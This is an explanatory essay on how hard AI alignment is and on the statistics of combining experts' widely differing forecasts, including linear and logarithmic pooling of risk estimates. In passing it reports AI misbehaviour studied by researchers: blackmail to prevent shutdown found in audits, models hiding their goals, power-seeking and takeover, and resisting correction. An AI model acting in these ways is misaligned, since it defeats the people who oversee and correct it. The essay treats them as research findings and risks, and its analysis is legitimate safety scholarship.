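# Combining expert estimates of AI alignment difficulty when the experts sharply disagree

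## How far apart expert views on alignment difficulty are

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. When people can check a system's work, they can align it largely by finding and correcting its faults. This gets harder once the system is better at the work than they are. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares people in that position to a chess novice, who has little chance of spotting a grandmaster's bad moves.

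Alignment difficulty is the amount of research, time or money it takes to align an advanced AI system. Researchers who have spent years on alignment disagree widely about how difficult it is. Some think present methods are nearly enough. Others think the work needs decades, or that nobody will finish it before someone builds a superintelligence, a system far smarter than any human. Governments, funders and AI companies still have to act on some estimate. Statistical methods for combining expert opinions into one forecast give different answers when the experts are far apart, so it helps to know first what the experts disagree about.

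### Scales of difficulty

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, grades alignment difficulty by the cost of preventing catastrophe as a share of the system's development cost. Alignment is easy if that share is perhaps 1 to 10%, of medium difficulty at 10 to 100%, and hard or near impossible above that. The agenda also lists "We don't know" as a possibility.

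Dafoe subdivides the medium grade by incentives. Companies may already have good reason to pay for safety, or they may acquire one after a few accidents. Society may cope imperfectly, as it has with nuclear weapons. Or profit, rivalry and overconfidence may keep anyone from spending two years working on the finished system, making a problem that this work would solve almost impossible. Two people can therefore agree on how much technical work alignment requires and still expect opposite outcomes.

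The best-known chart is one that Chris Olah of Anthropic posted on Twitter in 2023. Its horizontal axis marks five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo program, P vs. NP (a famous open problem about what computers can solve quickly) and impossible. Curves above the axis show how different groups spread their belief along it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) describes Anthropic's curve as having one peak between steam engine and Apollo and another around impossible, so no single point on the axis can summarize it.

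The same essay tries to estimate how many person-years of work the marks represent. Making steam engines safe took some 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. Alignment and safety research since 2001 comes to between 3,600 and 27,000, and the author guesses that the job is 10 to 20% done. If progress were proportional to effort, a middle figure of 10,000 person-years so far would imply a total of 50,000 to 100,000. All of these estimates are very rough. The author got the labour figures by asking Claude and ChatGPT, and some of their ranges for alignment did not overlap.

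Mathematicians have put only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P vs. NP, a tiny fraction of the labour that went into Apollo, yet P vs. NP is further to the right on Olah's chart. Past Apollo, then, the axis stops measuring labour and measures how much the solution depends on a new idea that extra money and staff may not produce. The moon landing's position also differs between scales. It is in the middle of Olah's chart but at the hard end of Dafoe's, where Dafoe adds the condition "without ever having done a test launch".

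The essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* builds on Olah's chart but replaces the historical comparisons with techniques. Each level is defined by what would be enough to align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world's course).

| Level | What would be enough |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary training; systems follow the common-sense reading of their goals |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate outputs, and training favours the ones they rate highly |
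| 3 | Constitutional AI: AI-generated feedback on top of the human ratings |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI helps people supervise work that they could not judge alone |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have improved |
| 6 | Oversight with interpretability tools, which examine processes inside the model |
| 7 | Risky but containable experiments on systems that defeat everything above |
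| 8 | Theory that predicts misalignment in advance, because experiments come too late or are unsafe |
| 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing; alignment is impossible in principle |

Two assumptions divide the levels in the table. Levels above 3 assume that a system can earn perfect ratings from people while pursuing something else. Levels above 7 assume what the researcher Nate Soares calls a sharp left turn, in which systems suddenly become capable enough to escape every earlier alignment method. The essay, written when GPT-4 was the state of the art, placed the methods then in use between levels 2 and 3 and suggested that each new model might need methods from a higher level than the last.

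The scale ranks levels of difficulty but doesn't measure the distances between them. The author suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, but cannot say how big.

"Enough" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a technique must work however intelligent the system becomes, or only that it must align a system capable enough to reduce the danger, for example by doing alignment research. People who take the second reading can think superintelligence is extremely hard to align and still be optimists.

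### Where researchers stood in 2025 and 2026

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is close to the easy end. He left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (early 2026). He argues that language models come to understand human values without special effort because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. He also argues that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". New models are expensive and improve gradually, so he does not expect one to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else before its makers can correct it. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress.

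Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more guarded. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he argues that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", partly because of measured progress. Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025 in automated audits, where one AI agent tries to tempt a model into misbehaving and another AI judges the transcript. Simple changes to the training data reduced one class of misbehaviour, which includes blackmail to prevent a shutdown, to roughly zero.

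Leike also argues that researchers only need a model they can trust that is as good as they are at alignment research, and don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. He says they will be able to read and understand what such a model does.

Leike concedes that auditing is a very imperfect measure, that current models are alignment "on easy mode", and that supervising systems people cannot follow remains unsolved. His team also made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks whose results are hard to judge. A reader commenting on the essay objects that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Leike does not address this objection.

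Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, works with the same models but interprets the evidence differently. He too considers most current models "pretty well aligned". But his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that developers have not yet faced the hard parts, because people can still check what today's models do and the misaligned ones have been easy to catch. Success so far therefore does little to rule out a problem on the scale of the Apollo program.

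Hubinger is unusual in attaching numbers to his reasons. At the beginning of 2024 he listed three ways in which training could go catastrophically wrong:

- Learning to predict text might produce a misaligned system by itself. He gave this 5 to 10%, and has since lowered it to 1 to 5%.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success by trial and error, might bring out a misaligned character that the model had picked up from text. He gave this 10 to 15%.
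- Long-running tasks such as managing a company might reward the pursuit of power and resources. He gave this 20 to 25%, and it still worries him most, because companies have done little training of that kind.

Leike and Hubinger both want AI to do much of the alignment research. Hubinger doubts that this lets people avoid the hard parts, because aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of them first.

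Others in the middle emphasise evidence or effort. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' plans might work but that compelling evidence is missing for the step from human-level to superhuman systems, according to Reed's (2026) summary of a June podcast interview with him. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic scalable oversight has worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and has written that it could fall to 7% with international coordination and serious investment. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes that safe systems are possible but that companies will not build them without regulation.

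The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the problem for more than twenty years, is at the hard end of the range. MIRI (2026) wrote in May that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, fears there will not be enough time for trial and error. Many who share this pessimism also expect most current techniques to fail on a superintelligence, and think the real solution needs a conceptual advance that few people, if any, are working on.

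On this view, good behaviour from today's models proves little. Anthropic conceded something similar in 2023, warning that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. This is largely why the 2025 results changed Leike's view so much but would probably not change MIRI's.

MIRI wants the world to delay superintelligence "for as long as necessary", which is a policy and contains no forecast in years. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a date in a July 2026 proposal. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, to give society time to prepare and to solve the problems it raises. This proposed fourteen-year delay is not an estimate of how long alignment will take.

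These people are not a random sample. Leike, Hubinger and Olah all work at Anthropic, and a company that advertises its concern for safety probably attracts people with moderate views, because very relaxed people have less reason to join it and very worried people may refuse to work for any AI developer. Their percentages are also for different things. Dalrymple's figure is for extinction, while Greenblatt's is for misalignment risk in a world that makes a large effort. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could cover much besides misalignment. Risk skeptics and concerned experts have also made formal forecasts on shared questions, which are easier to compare.

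### Odds, calibration and scores

Three hypothetical researchers estimate the probability that misalignment will cause a catastrophe if developers build a superhuman system with methods like today's. The optimist says 5%, the researcher in the middle says 25% and the pessimist says 90%.

A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). The pessimist's 90% gives odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. The middle researcher's odds are 1 to 3, and the optimist's are 1 to 19. Log odds are the logarithm (here, the natural logarithm) of the odds, so 90% becomes ln 9 ≈ 2.20. An even chance has log odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log odds.

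Log odds are useful because evidence adds to them. Suppose that researchers catch a model hiding its goals, and that everyone agrees such a finding is three times as likely if the true answer is yes. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, each person's odds triple. The optimist goes from 5% to about 14%, the middle researcher from 25% to 50%, and the pessimist from 90% to about 96%. In percentage points these are very different moves. In log odds each of the three has moved by ln 3, or 1.10. (In practice the camps, meaning groups of experts who give similar estimates for similar reasons, would argue about the factor of three as well. Leike and Hubinger differ on just this sort of thing.)

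Forecasters are calibrated when their probabilities match how often things happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of forty events a 25% chance, about ten will occur. Calibration doesn't measure the quality of any single forecast, and it doesn't require much insight. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain as the forecast for every day can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

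A scoring rule assigns each forecast a score once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. The pessimist, who gave the catastrophe a probability of 0.9, scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so closer to zero is better. The pessimist scores ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 if the catastrophe happens and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 if it does not.

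| Forecast | Odds | Log odds | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Log score if yes | Log score if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 | 0.903 | 0.003 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 25% | 0.333 | −1.10 | 0.563 | 0.063 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 0.010 | 0.810 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

Both the Brier score and the log score reward honesty. Someone who believes 25% but announces 5% to sound reassuring can expect a Brier score of about 0.23, against 0.19 for reporting 25%. The rules differ in how they treat extreme confidence. If the catastrophe came, an optimist who had said 0.1% instead of 5% would see their Brier penalty rise only from 0.90 to just under 1. Their log score would fall from −3.0 to −6.9, and it has no lower limit.

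Neither rule can settle the argument about alignment in time to help, because the main question resolves only once, and a bad enough outcome may leave no one alive to score the forecasts. Any evidence of the experts' calibration has to come from other questions.

### Why "nearly solved" and "decades" have no ready-made average

An average on the ten-level scale has no clear meaning. Level 5 is halfway between level 2 and level 8 only because of how the essay's rows are numbered. Splitting one row in two would change the average even if nobody's beliefs changed.

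Probabilities can be averaged in more than one way. The plain average of 5%, 25% and 90% is 40%, while averaging their log odds and converting back to a probability gives about 35%.

The gap is wider when the estimates are in years. Suppose "nearly solved" means 3 more years of work and "decades" means 30. The ordinary average is 16.5 years. The geometric mean, which is above 3 by the same factor as it is below 30, is about 9.5 years. A third method is to average speeds. One expert thinks the field completes a third of the job each year and the other thinks it completes a thirtieth. At the average of those speeds, the job takes about 5.5 years.

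Suppose superhuman systems arrive in ten years. Alignment would then come 6.5 years too late if it takes 16.5 years, just in time if it takes 9.5, and 4.5 years early if it takes 5.5. All three averages are calculated correctly, so which one to use depends on what one believes about the experts' errors, for instance whether an estimate is more likely to be off by ten years or by a factor of three.

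## Turning views on difficulty into numbers that can be combined

One researcher gives a probability of doom, another gives a number of years, and a third says alignment is about as hard as the moon landing. Anyone who wants to average these answers must first convert them into estimates of the same quantity.

### Three forms of estimate

A forecaster can give the probability that researchers will have solved alignment by some date, such as 40% by 2036.

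A distribution over years of work contains more information than a probability of success by a single date, because it gives the chance of finishing by any date. The single probability isn't enough to reconstruct the distribution. For example, "40% by 2036" fits a forecaster who otherwise expects success by 2040, but it also fits one who thinks nobody will ever solve the problem if it is still open in 2036. The second forecaster's distribution needs a separate probability for "never".

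How long the work takes also depends on how many people do it. The lower of the two totals in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* leaves about 40,000 person-years to go. That would take 2,000 researchers 20 years, or 8,000 researchers 5 years, if the work can be divided among them without loss of efficiency. The essay also compares the cost of the job to that of Apollo, roughly $200 billion in current prices. Turning that figure into a date requires an estimate of how fast the field could usefully spend the money.

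The remaining form is the probability that researchers solve alignment before dangerous AI arrives. This is usually what a government or funder wants to know, but it combines a forecast about alignment with a forecast about AI progress.

### Solving alignment in time

Let T_align be the date on which researchers solve alignment, and let F_align(t) be the probability that they have done so by date t. Let T_AI be the date on which dangerous AI arrives, with probability density f_AI(t), so that f_AI(t) dt is the probability that it arrives within a short interval dt around t.

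If dangerous AI arrives at t, alignment is in time with probability F_align(t). Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible arrival date gives

P(T_align before T_AI) = ∫ f_AI(t) F_align(t) dt

Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in year 5 or year 20, and alignment is equally likely to take 4 or 15 years. Alignment is ready half the time if AI arrives in year 5 and always ready if it arrives in year 20, so the probability of success is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 75%.

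This calculation assumes that how long alignment takes is independent of when AI arrives. If the two are related, the probability of success can change even though both forecasts stay the same. If fast AI always goes with fast alignment, alignment takes 4 years when AI arrives in year 5 and 15 years when AI arrives in year 20, so success is certain. If fast AI always goes with slow alignment, the probability of success falls to 50%.

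The timing of alignment and the arrival of AI may depend on each other in ways that raise or lower the chance that alignment is ready in time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that developers cannot make good use of uncontrollable systems for automated research, so slow progress on alignment may delay more capable AI. That delay would raise the chance. A race between companies would lower it by bringing AI forward and drawing staff away from safety. A forecaster who expects such effects can replace F_align(t) with the chance that alignment is ready by t *given that AI arrives at t*.

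If dangerous AI may never arrive, the formula must also divide the integral by the probability that dangerous AI arrives. For example, if there is a 20% chance that it never arrives, the integral cannot exceed 80%, even if alignment is finished tomorrow. Dividing the integral by 0.8 gives the probability of success if dangerous AI does arrive.

*Safety timelines*, a forum post from Apart Research, applies the formula to a real forecast. Fourteen people at a meeting in London drew their timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a whiteboard, and then their timelines for alignment, which very few of them had thought about before. The post turns the few alignment answers into a bell curve centred on 2037, then fifteen years away, with a standard deviation of ten years. It compares this curve with the public forecasting site Metaculus's forecast for "weak" AGI, an early form, and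 finds a 58.73% chance that alignment comes first.

The two decimals are hard to take seriously. A bell curve that wide implies an almost 7% chance that alignment was solved before the post was written. A commenter also objected that the two dates are very unlikely to be independent, and the person who replied conceded that the calculation was only an illustration.

### Difficulty depends on the system

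A probability of solving alignment by 2036 is incomplete unless it also specifies how capable the system is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that researchers expect most current techniques to work only within a limited range of capabilities. An optimist expects difficulty to hardly increase with capability, while a pessimist expects it to increase sharply, so the two may agree about today's models and still disagree widely about superintelligence.

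Experts may also have different systems in mind, because "enough" can be read two ways in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*. The same researcher could estimate a 70% chance of aligning an AI that does good alignment research by 2036, and a 10% chance of aligning a superintelligence by then. Averaging one person's 70% with another's 10% would be a mistake if the estimates refer to different systems.

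Both dates in the formula have to refer to the same level of capability. *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* puts the deadline at the first deployment of an AI capable of taking over, and argues that researchers can learn from experiments and failures before then. Weak AGI may come well before that point, and if it does, the deadline used in *Safety timelines* is too early.

### Why risk figures are poor stand-ins for difficulty

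Most published estimates are of the risk of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". That risk depends on several things besides the difficulty of alignment, so a high estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the expert thinks alignment is hard.

Suppose Expert A thinks alignment has a 25% chance of failing and that failure would have an 80% chance of leading to catastrophe, while Expert B puts those chances at 80% and 25%. If catastrophe can come only through failed alignment, both experts put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. Averaging their risk figures would hide how sharply they disagree about difficulty.

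*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the same point with four factors: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are misaligned, and whether it would resist correction if its goals went wrong later. The paper uses made-up probabilities as illustrations. Setting all four to 50% gives a risk of 19%. Setting arrival to 100%, takeover and misalignment to 30% each, and resistance to correction to 50% gives 20%.

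Real ones exist for a longer chain. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the risk by 2070 into six premises:

1. Developers will be able to build powerful AI agents.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power in ways that do great damage.
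5. This will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's own were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%.

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, collected outside estimates of the same premises, and he published them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021, later extended). Open Philanthropy also paid for a panel of superforecasters, generalists with accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith discusses their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

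| Forecaster | Premise 3: alignment is much harder | Overall risk by 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 5% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 58% | 1% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 65% |

The superforecasters think alignment is harder than Carlsmith does, yet their risk estimate is a fifth of his. Wallace and the engineer are real-life counterparts of experts A and B. Wallace's risk estimate is low because he sees only a 10% chance that powerful agents will become feasible by 2070. The engineer thinks they almost certainly will, but sees only a 10% chance that misaligned ones will do great damage. Judging difficulty by the last column would make the two seem to agree about it.

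Risk can also change while difficulty stays the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing AI companies, assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and 40% if the companies first pause for twelve months. In one version of the model, coordination lengthens the final stage before superhuman AI to 84 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%. These numbers are not evidence about the real world, but they illustrate how much a risk estimate can depend on policy.

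### Multiply first or average first

There are two ways to combine risk estimates that experts have split into factors, and the example of experts A and B shows how much the choice affects the result.

| | Alignment fails | Catastrophe if it fails | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Expert B | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Average | 52.5% | 52.5% | 20% |

Averaging the two products gives 20%. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives 52.5% × 52.5% = 27.6%. The second answer is higher because the expert who thinks failure more likely also thinks it less deadly, and averaging the factors separately ignores that connection. If one expert had instead given 80% for both factors and the other 25% for both, the average of the products would be 35%, higher than the 27.6% from averaging the factors first.

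Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, defend pooling the factors first. A group settles its probabilities for "basic" events, the ones its members judge directly, and then works out the rest, allowing for correlations. Dietrich and List warn that agreement on a derived event can be "spurious" when people don't agree on its basis, as with the shared 20%. They concede that no purely formal test identifies the basic events, so the answer can depend on how someone chose to split the question.

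Averaging each factor across the experts first makes sense when the experts know about different things and their reasons for one factor have little to do with the other. For example, a machine learning researcher may be better at judging whether alignment fails, while a disaster response specialist may know more about whether society could contain the failure. In such cases the group wants the best available estimate of each factor, and preserving each expert's overall view matters little.

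Averaging the products is better when each expert's estimates of the factors depend on one another. Expert B may think failures will be common because they will be visible and easy to correct. Expert A may think developers will fix all the visible failures, leaving only rare, well-hidden ones that are much deadlier. Combining B's high chance of failure with A's high chance that a failure leads to catastrophe describes a world neither expert believes in.

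Anyone who chooses 20% has to give up one of the 52.5% figures. If the group's chance of failure stays at 52.5%, its chance of catastrophe after a failure must be 20/52.5, or 38%. That is closer to B's 25% than to A's 80% because most of the probability of failure comes from B. For the narrower question of how difficult alignment is, the relevant average is the 52.5% chance that it fails.

The superforecasters' figures show a similar gap. Their median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, while the median of their overall answers was 1%. The product of the medians generally differs from the median of the products, even if every forecaster is consistent. At least one superforecaster was also inconsistent, giving an overall risk of 15% when their own six answers multiply to 0.4%.

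Splitting a question into steps can also bias the answers. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland complains that Carlsmith's chain makes people think about avoiding catastrophe when they should be thinking about reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Someone who gives 70% to each of six steps towards catastrophe gets a 12% risk, but if the same person gives 70% to each of six steps that safety requires, the risk is 88%. Experts should also estimate the overall risk directly, and explain any large gap between that estimate and the one calculated from the steps.

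### Disagreement about meaning and disagreement about fact

*Safety timelines* gave a 59% chance that alignment would be solved before weak AGI. In December 2024, 212 forecasters gave a median answer of 1% to Metaculus' question *Will the control problem be solved* before weak AGI. The forecasts were made at different times by different people, but a gap this wide suggests that the forecasters also had different ideas of what "solved" means.

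In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, handling it, solving it forever and solving it completely. Society might avoid the problem for a while by not building superintelligent agents, or handle it but miss out on most of the benefits. In earlier notes with the same title, Carlsmith calls his definition of solving the problem "somewhat deviant" because it doesn't require the systems to be aligned in the usual sense. A stricter reader might not call alignment solved if the systems behave well only under heavy control.

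Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that there is a fixed event to forecast. Human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI, and judging alignment by its results leaves open how long to wait before judging. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The AI would have looked aligned by the standards of the time. If transformers later caused severe harm, anyone judging by results would have to relabel the AI as misaligned. Großmann would presumably give a very low probability to alignment being "solved once and for all", but we could infer little from that about how well he expects particular methods to work.

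One way to check whether experts mean the same thing by "solved" is to describe one future in detail and ask them whether it counts. Suppose that by 2036 companies have run superhuman systems for five years under constant monitoring without a serious incident, but nobody can show that the next generation will be safe. An optimist and a pessimist might both give this future a 60% probability. If only the optimist calls it "solved", their forecasts for "alignment solved by 2036" may be 50 points or more apart even though they agree about what will happen. Pooling the forecasts can't fix this, so the experts have to agree on a description of the outcome first. Any gap that remains is then a disagreement about facts.

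Such a description has to be checkable. *Safety timelines* suggests asking fifteen recognised experts how confident they are that a proposed solution will make advanced AI improve human flourishing, and counting the problem as solved if their average confidence passes a threshold such as 85%. The question is then answerable, but the result would depend heavily on who chose the experts.

Risk figures also depend on how forecasters interpret the terms. The superforecasters gave only 40% to Carlsmith's last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which he regards as largely a philosophical question. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5% without changing any prediction about AI.

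### A checklist before pooling

Before anyone pools a set of estimates, they should pass these checks:

1. **Outcome.** The experts would all recognise the same future as "solved".
2. **System.** They have the same level of AI capability in mind.
3. **Clock.** They use the same deadline and the same unit. Calendar years, person-years and dollars don't mix.
4. **Conditions.** They make the same assumptions about funding, regulation, methods and whether dangerous AI arrives at all.
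5. **Stage.** They all estimate the failure of alignment, or all estimate the catastrophe that may follow.
6. **Never.** Anyone who thinks alignment may be impossible has given that a probability.
7. **Consistency.** Each expert's factors roughly match that expert's total, and the chance of success by a later date is never lower than by an earlier one.
8. **Date.** The estimates are recent enough to reflect similar evidence.

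*Safety timelines* also averages 24 published risk figures, and its mean of 28.73% fails several of these checks. Some of the figures run to 2070, others to 2100, and others have no deadline. The post says that all of them assume AGI arrives "in some form or another", but Wallace's 2% includes his 90% chance that powerful agents do not become feasible by 2070. If they do become feasible by then, his estimate of the risk is closer to 20%.

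The three hypothetical researchers' estimates of 5%, 25% and 90% are easier to combine because they share an event, a level of capability and an assumption about methods. But they are probabilities of catastrophe, so they measure alignment difficulty only if the researchers also agree on what happens when alignment fails. If all three think a misaligned superhuman system would certainly cause a catastrophe, then 5%, 25% and 90% are also their probabilities that alignment fails with methods like today's, and can be pooled.

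## Linear and logarithmic pooling of a probability

For the three hypothetical researchers, averaging the probabilities gives 40% and averaging the log odds gives 35%. That difference would rarely change anyone's mind, but the choice of method matters far more when one side puts the risk close to zero.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it discuss the subject for eight weeks. Each estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports final medians of 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group. These are estimates of risk, but the arithmetic for pooling them would be the same for a probability that alignment fails.

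### The two formulas

A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. Expert *i* gives a probability pᵢ and has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The pooled probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, 0.12% and 20% pool to 0.5 × 0.12% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.06%.

A logarithmic pool uses multiplication. Raise each expert's probability of "yes" to the power of that expert's weight and multiply the results. Do the same with the probabilities of "no". The two products add up to less than 1 whenever the experts disagree, so the last step is to rescale them:

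P = p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ / [p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ + (1 − p₁)^w₁ × … × (1 − pₙ)^wₙ]

With two equal weights, the powers are square roots. The product for "yes" is √(0.0012 × 0.2) = 0.0155, and the product for "no" is √(0.9988 × 0.8) = 0.8939. They add up to 0.9094, so P = 0.0155/0.9094 = 1.70%.

Dividing P by 1 − P cancels the rescaling, and taking logarithms then gives a simpler version of the same formula:

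ln[P/(1 − P)] = w₁ ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] + … + wₙ ln[pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]

For a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling means averaging log odds. It is also called "geometric pooling" or "the geometric mean of odds." The concerned group's odds are 1 to 4 and the skeptics' are about 1 to 832. The pooled odds are about 1 to 58, which differ from each group's odds by a factor of 14.4.

Weights matter a great deal when the estimates are this far apart:

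| Weight on the 20% estimate | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4.10% | 0.35% |
| 50% | 10.06% | 1.70% |
| 80% | 16.02% | 7.92% |

Logarithmic pooling with four times as much weight on the concerned group as on the skeptics still gives a lower probability than linear pooling with equal weights.

### Pooling all 22 forecasts

Each median stands for a group whose members also disagree with one another. Rosenberg and colleagues list every participant's final forecast:

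- **Concerned:** 55%, 35%, 30% (three people), 20%, 18%, 17.5%, 10%, 9% and 2.4%.
- **Skeptics:** 2%, 1.1%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.2%, 0.12%, 0.1%, 0.07%, 0.02% and one in a million (two people).

With equal weights, the linear pool of the 22 is 11.9% and the logarithmic pool is 1.19%, a tenfold difference. The median is 2.2%.

The mean depends almost entirely on the concerned group. If all eleven skeptics had answered zero, the mean would have fallen only from 11.9% to 11.7%. The skeptics disagree with each other over whether the risk is one in fifty or one in a million, but this has practically no effect on the mean. The five highest forecasts make up more than two thirds of the total.

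Low forecasts affect the logarithmic pool much more than the linear pool. Leaving out the two people who said one in a million raises the logarithmic pool from 1.19% to 3.0%.

The median is the midpoint between the 11th and 12th forecasts, which are the highest among the skeptics (2%) and the lowest among the concerned participants (2.4%). The other forecasts don't affect the median as long as they stay on the same side of those two. At the start of the project, the same skeptic forecast 3% and the same concerned participant 4%, so the median was 3.5%. Their revisions account for the whole fall to 2.2%, and the concerned participant did not explain the change.

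A trimmed pool leaves out the most extreme forecasts at both ends before averaging. Dropping the two highest and the two lowest gives a trimmed mean of 9.6% and a trimmed logarithmic pool of 2.1%. Dropping five at each end lowers the trimmed mean to 6.8%, and dropping all but the middle two gives the median. The amount of trimming is therefore another choice that changes the answer, and the 22 forecasts provide no basis for making it.

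### How much one forecaster can change the answer

Suppose the skeptic at 0.1% had said one in a billion. Their odds would be a million times lower, so their log odds would fall by ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. The average log odds would fall by 1/22 of that, or 0.63. The logarithmic pool's odds would drop by 47%, from 1:83 to 1:155, and its probability would drop from 1.19% to 0.64%. The mean probability would fall by less than 0.005 percentage points.

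One person among 22 can move the mean by at most 100/22, or about 4.5 percentage points. The logarithmic pool has no such limit, because log odds fall without bound as a probability approaches zero.

Forecasters sometimes add or remove zeros for poor reasons. One skeptic in the study entered one in ten million, which they later said was a typo for one in a million. That typo alone would have lowered the logarithmic pool to 1.08%. Another changed a forecast tenfold "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The skeptic at 0.1% had also worked through a series of questions from Carlsmith and got about a hundredth of the figure they had been giving for the overall risk. They explained the gap partly by their dislike of forecasting 0%. Such forecasters sincerely believe that a catastrophe is very unlikely, but they have no firm opinion about how many zeros to write, and a logarithmic pool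 is highly sensitive to that number.

The makeup of the group matters too. The last column below replaces one of the two one-in-a-million skeptics with another concerned expert at 20%.

| Method | The 22 forecasts | 0.1% becomes one in a billion | One in a million becomes 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean (linear pool) | 11.9% | 11.9% | 12.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.7% |
| Median | 2.2% | 2.2% | 5.7% |
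| Trimmed logarithmic pool | 2.1% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.19% | 0.64% | 2.1% |

The median resists outliers in the middle column, as expected, but more than doubles in the last. Few forecasts lie between the two groups, so adding one person to the concerned side moves the midpoint into the gap between 2.4% and 9%. The organisers' decision to recruit eleven people from each side therefore largely determines the median, even though that decision provides no evidence about AI.

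### Splitting and merging outcomes

"Catastrophe" covers several outcomes. Suppose a concerned expert divides the 20% equally between misaligned AI and deliberate misuse by humans, while a skeptic puts almost all of the 0.12% on misalignment.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | No catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned expert | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Skeptic | 0.119% | 0.001% | 99.88% |
| Linear pool | 5.06% | 5.00% | 89.94% |
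| Logarithmic pool | 1.20% | 0.11% | 98.69% |

The linear pool still gives catastrophe a probability of 10.06%. The logarithmic pool now gives it 1.31%, down from 1.70%, though neither expert has changed their mind.

The linear pool gives the same total whether we add up the kinds of catastrophe before or after pooling, because the average of two sums equals the sum of the two averages. The logarithmic pool uses square roots, which don't add up this way. The experts' estimates for misuse differ ten-thousandfold, and the logarithmic pool sharply lowers the probability of any outcome when experts differ that much about it. Merging misuse with misalignment before pooling hides most of that disagreement.

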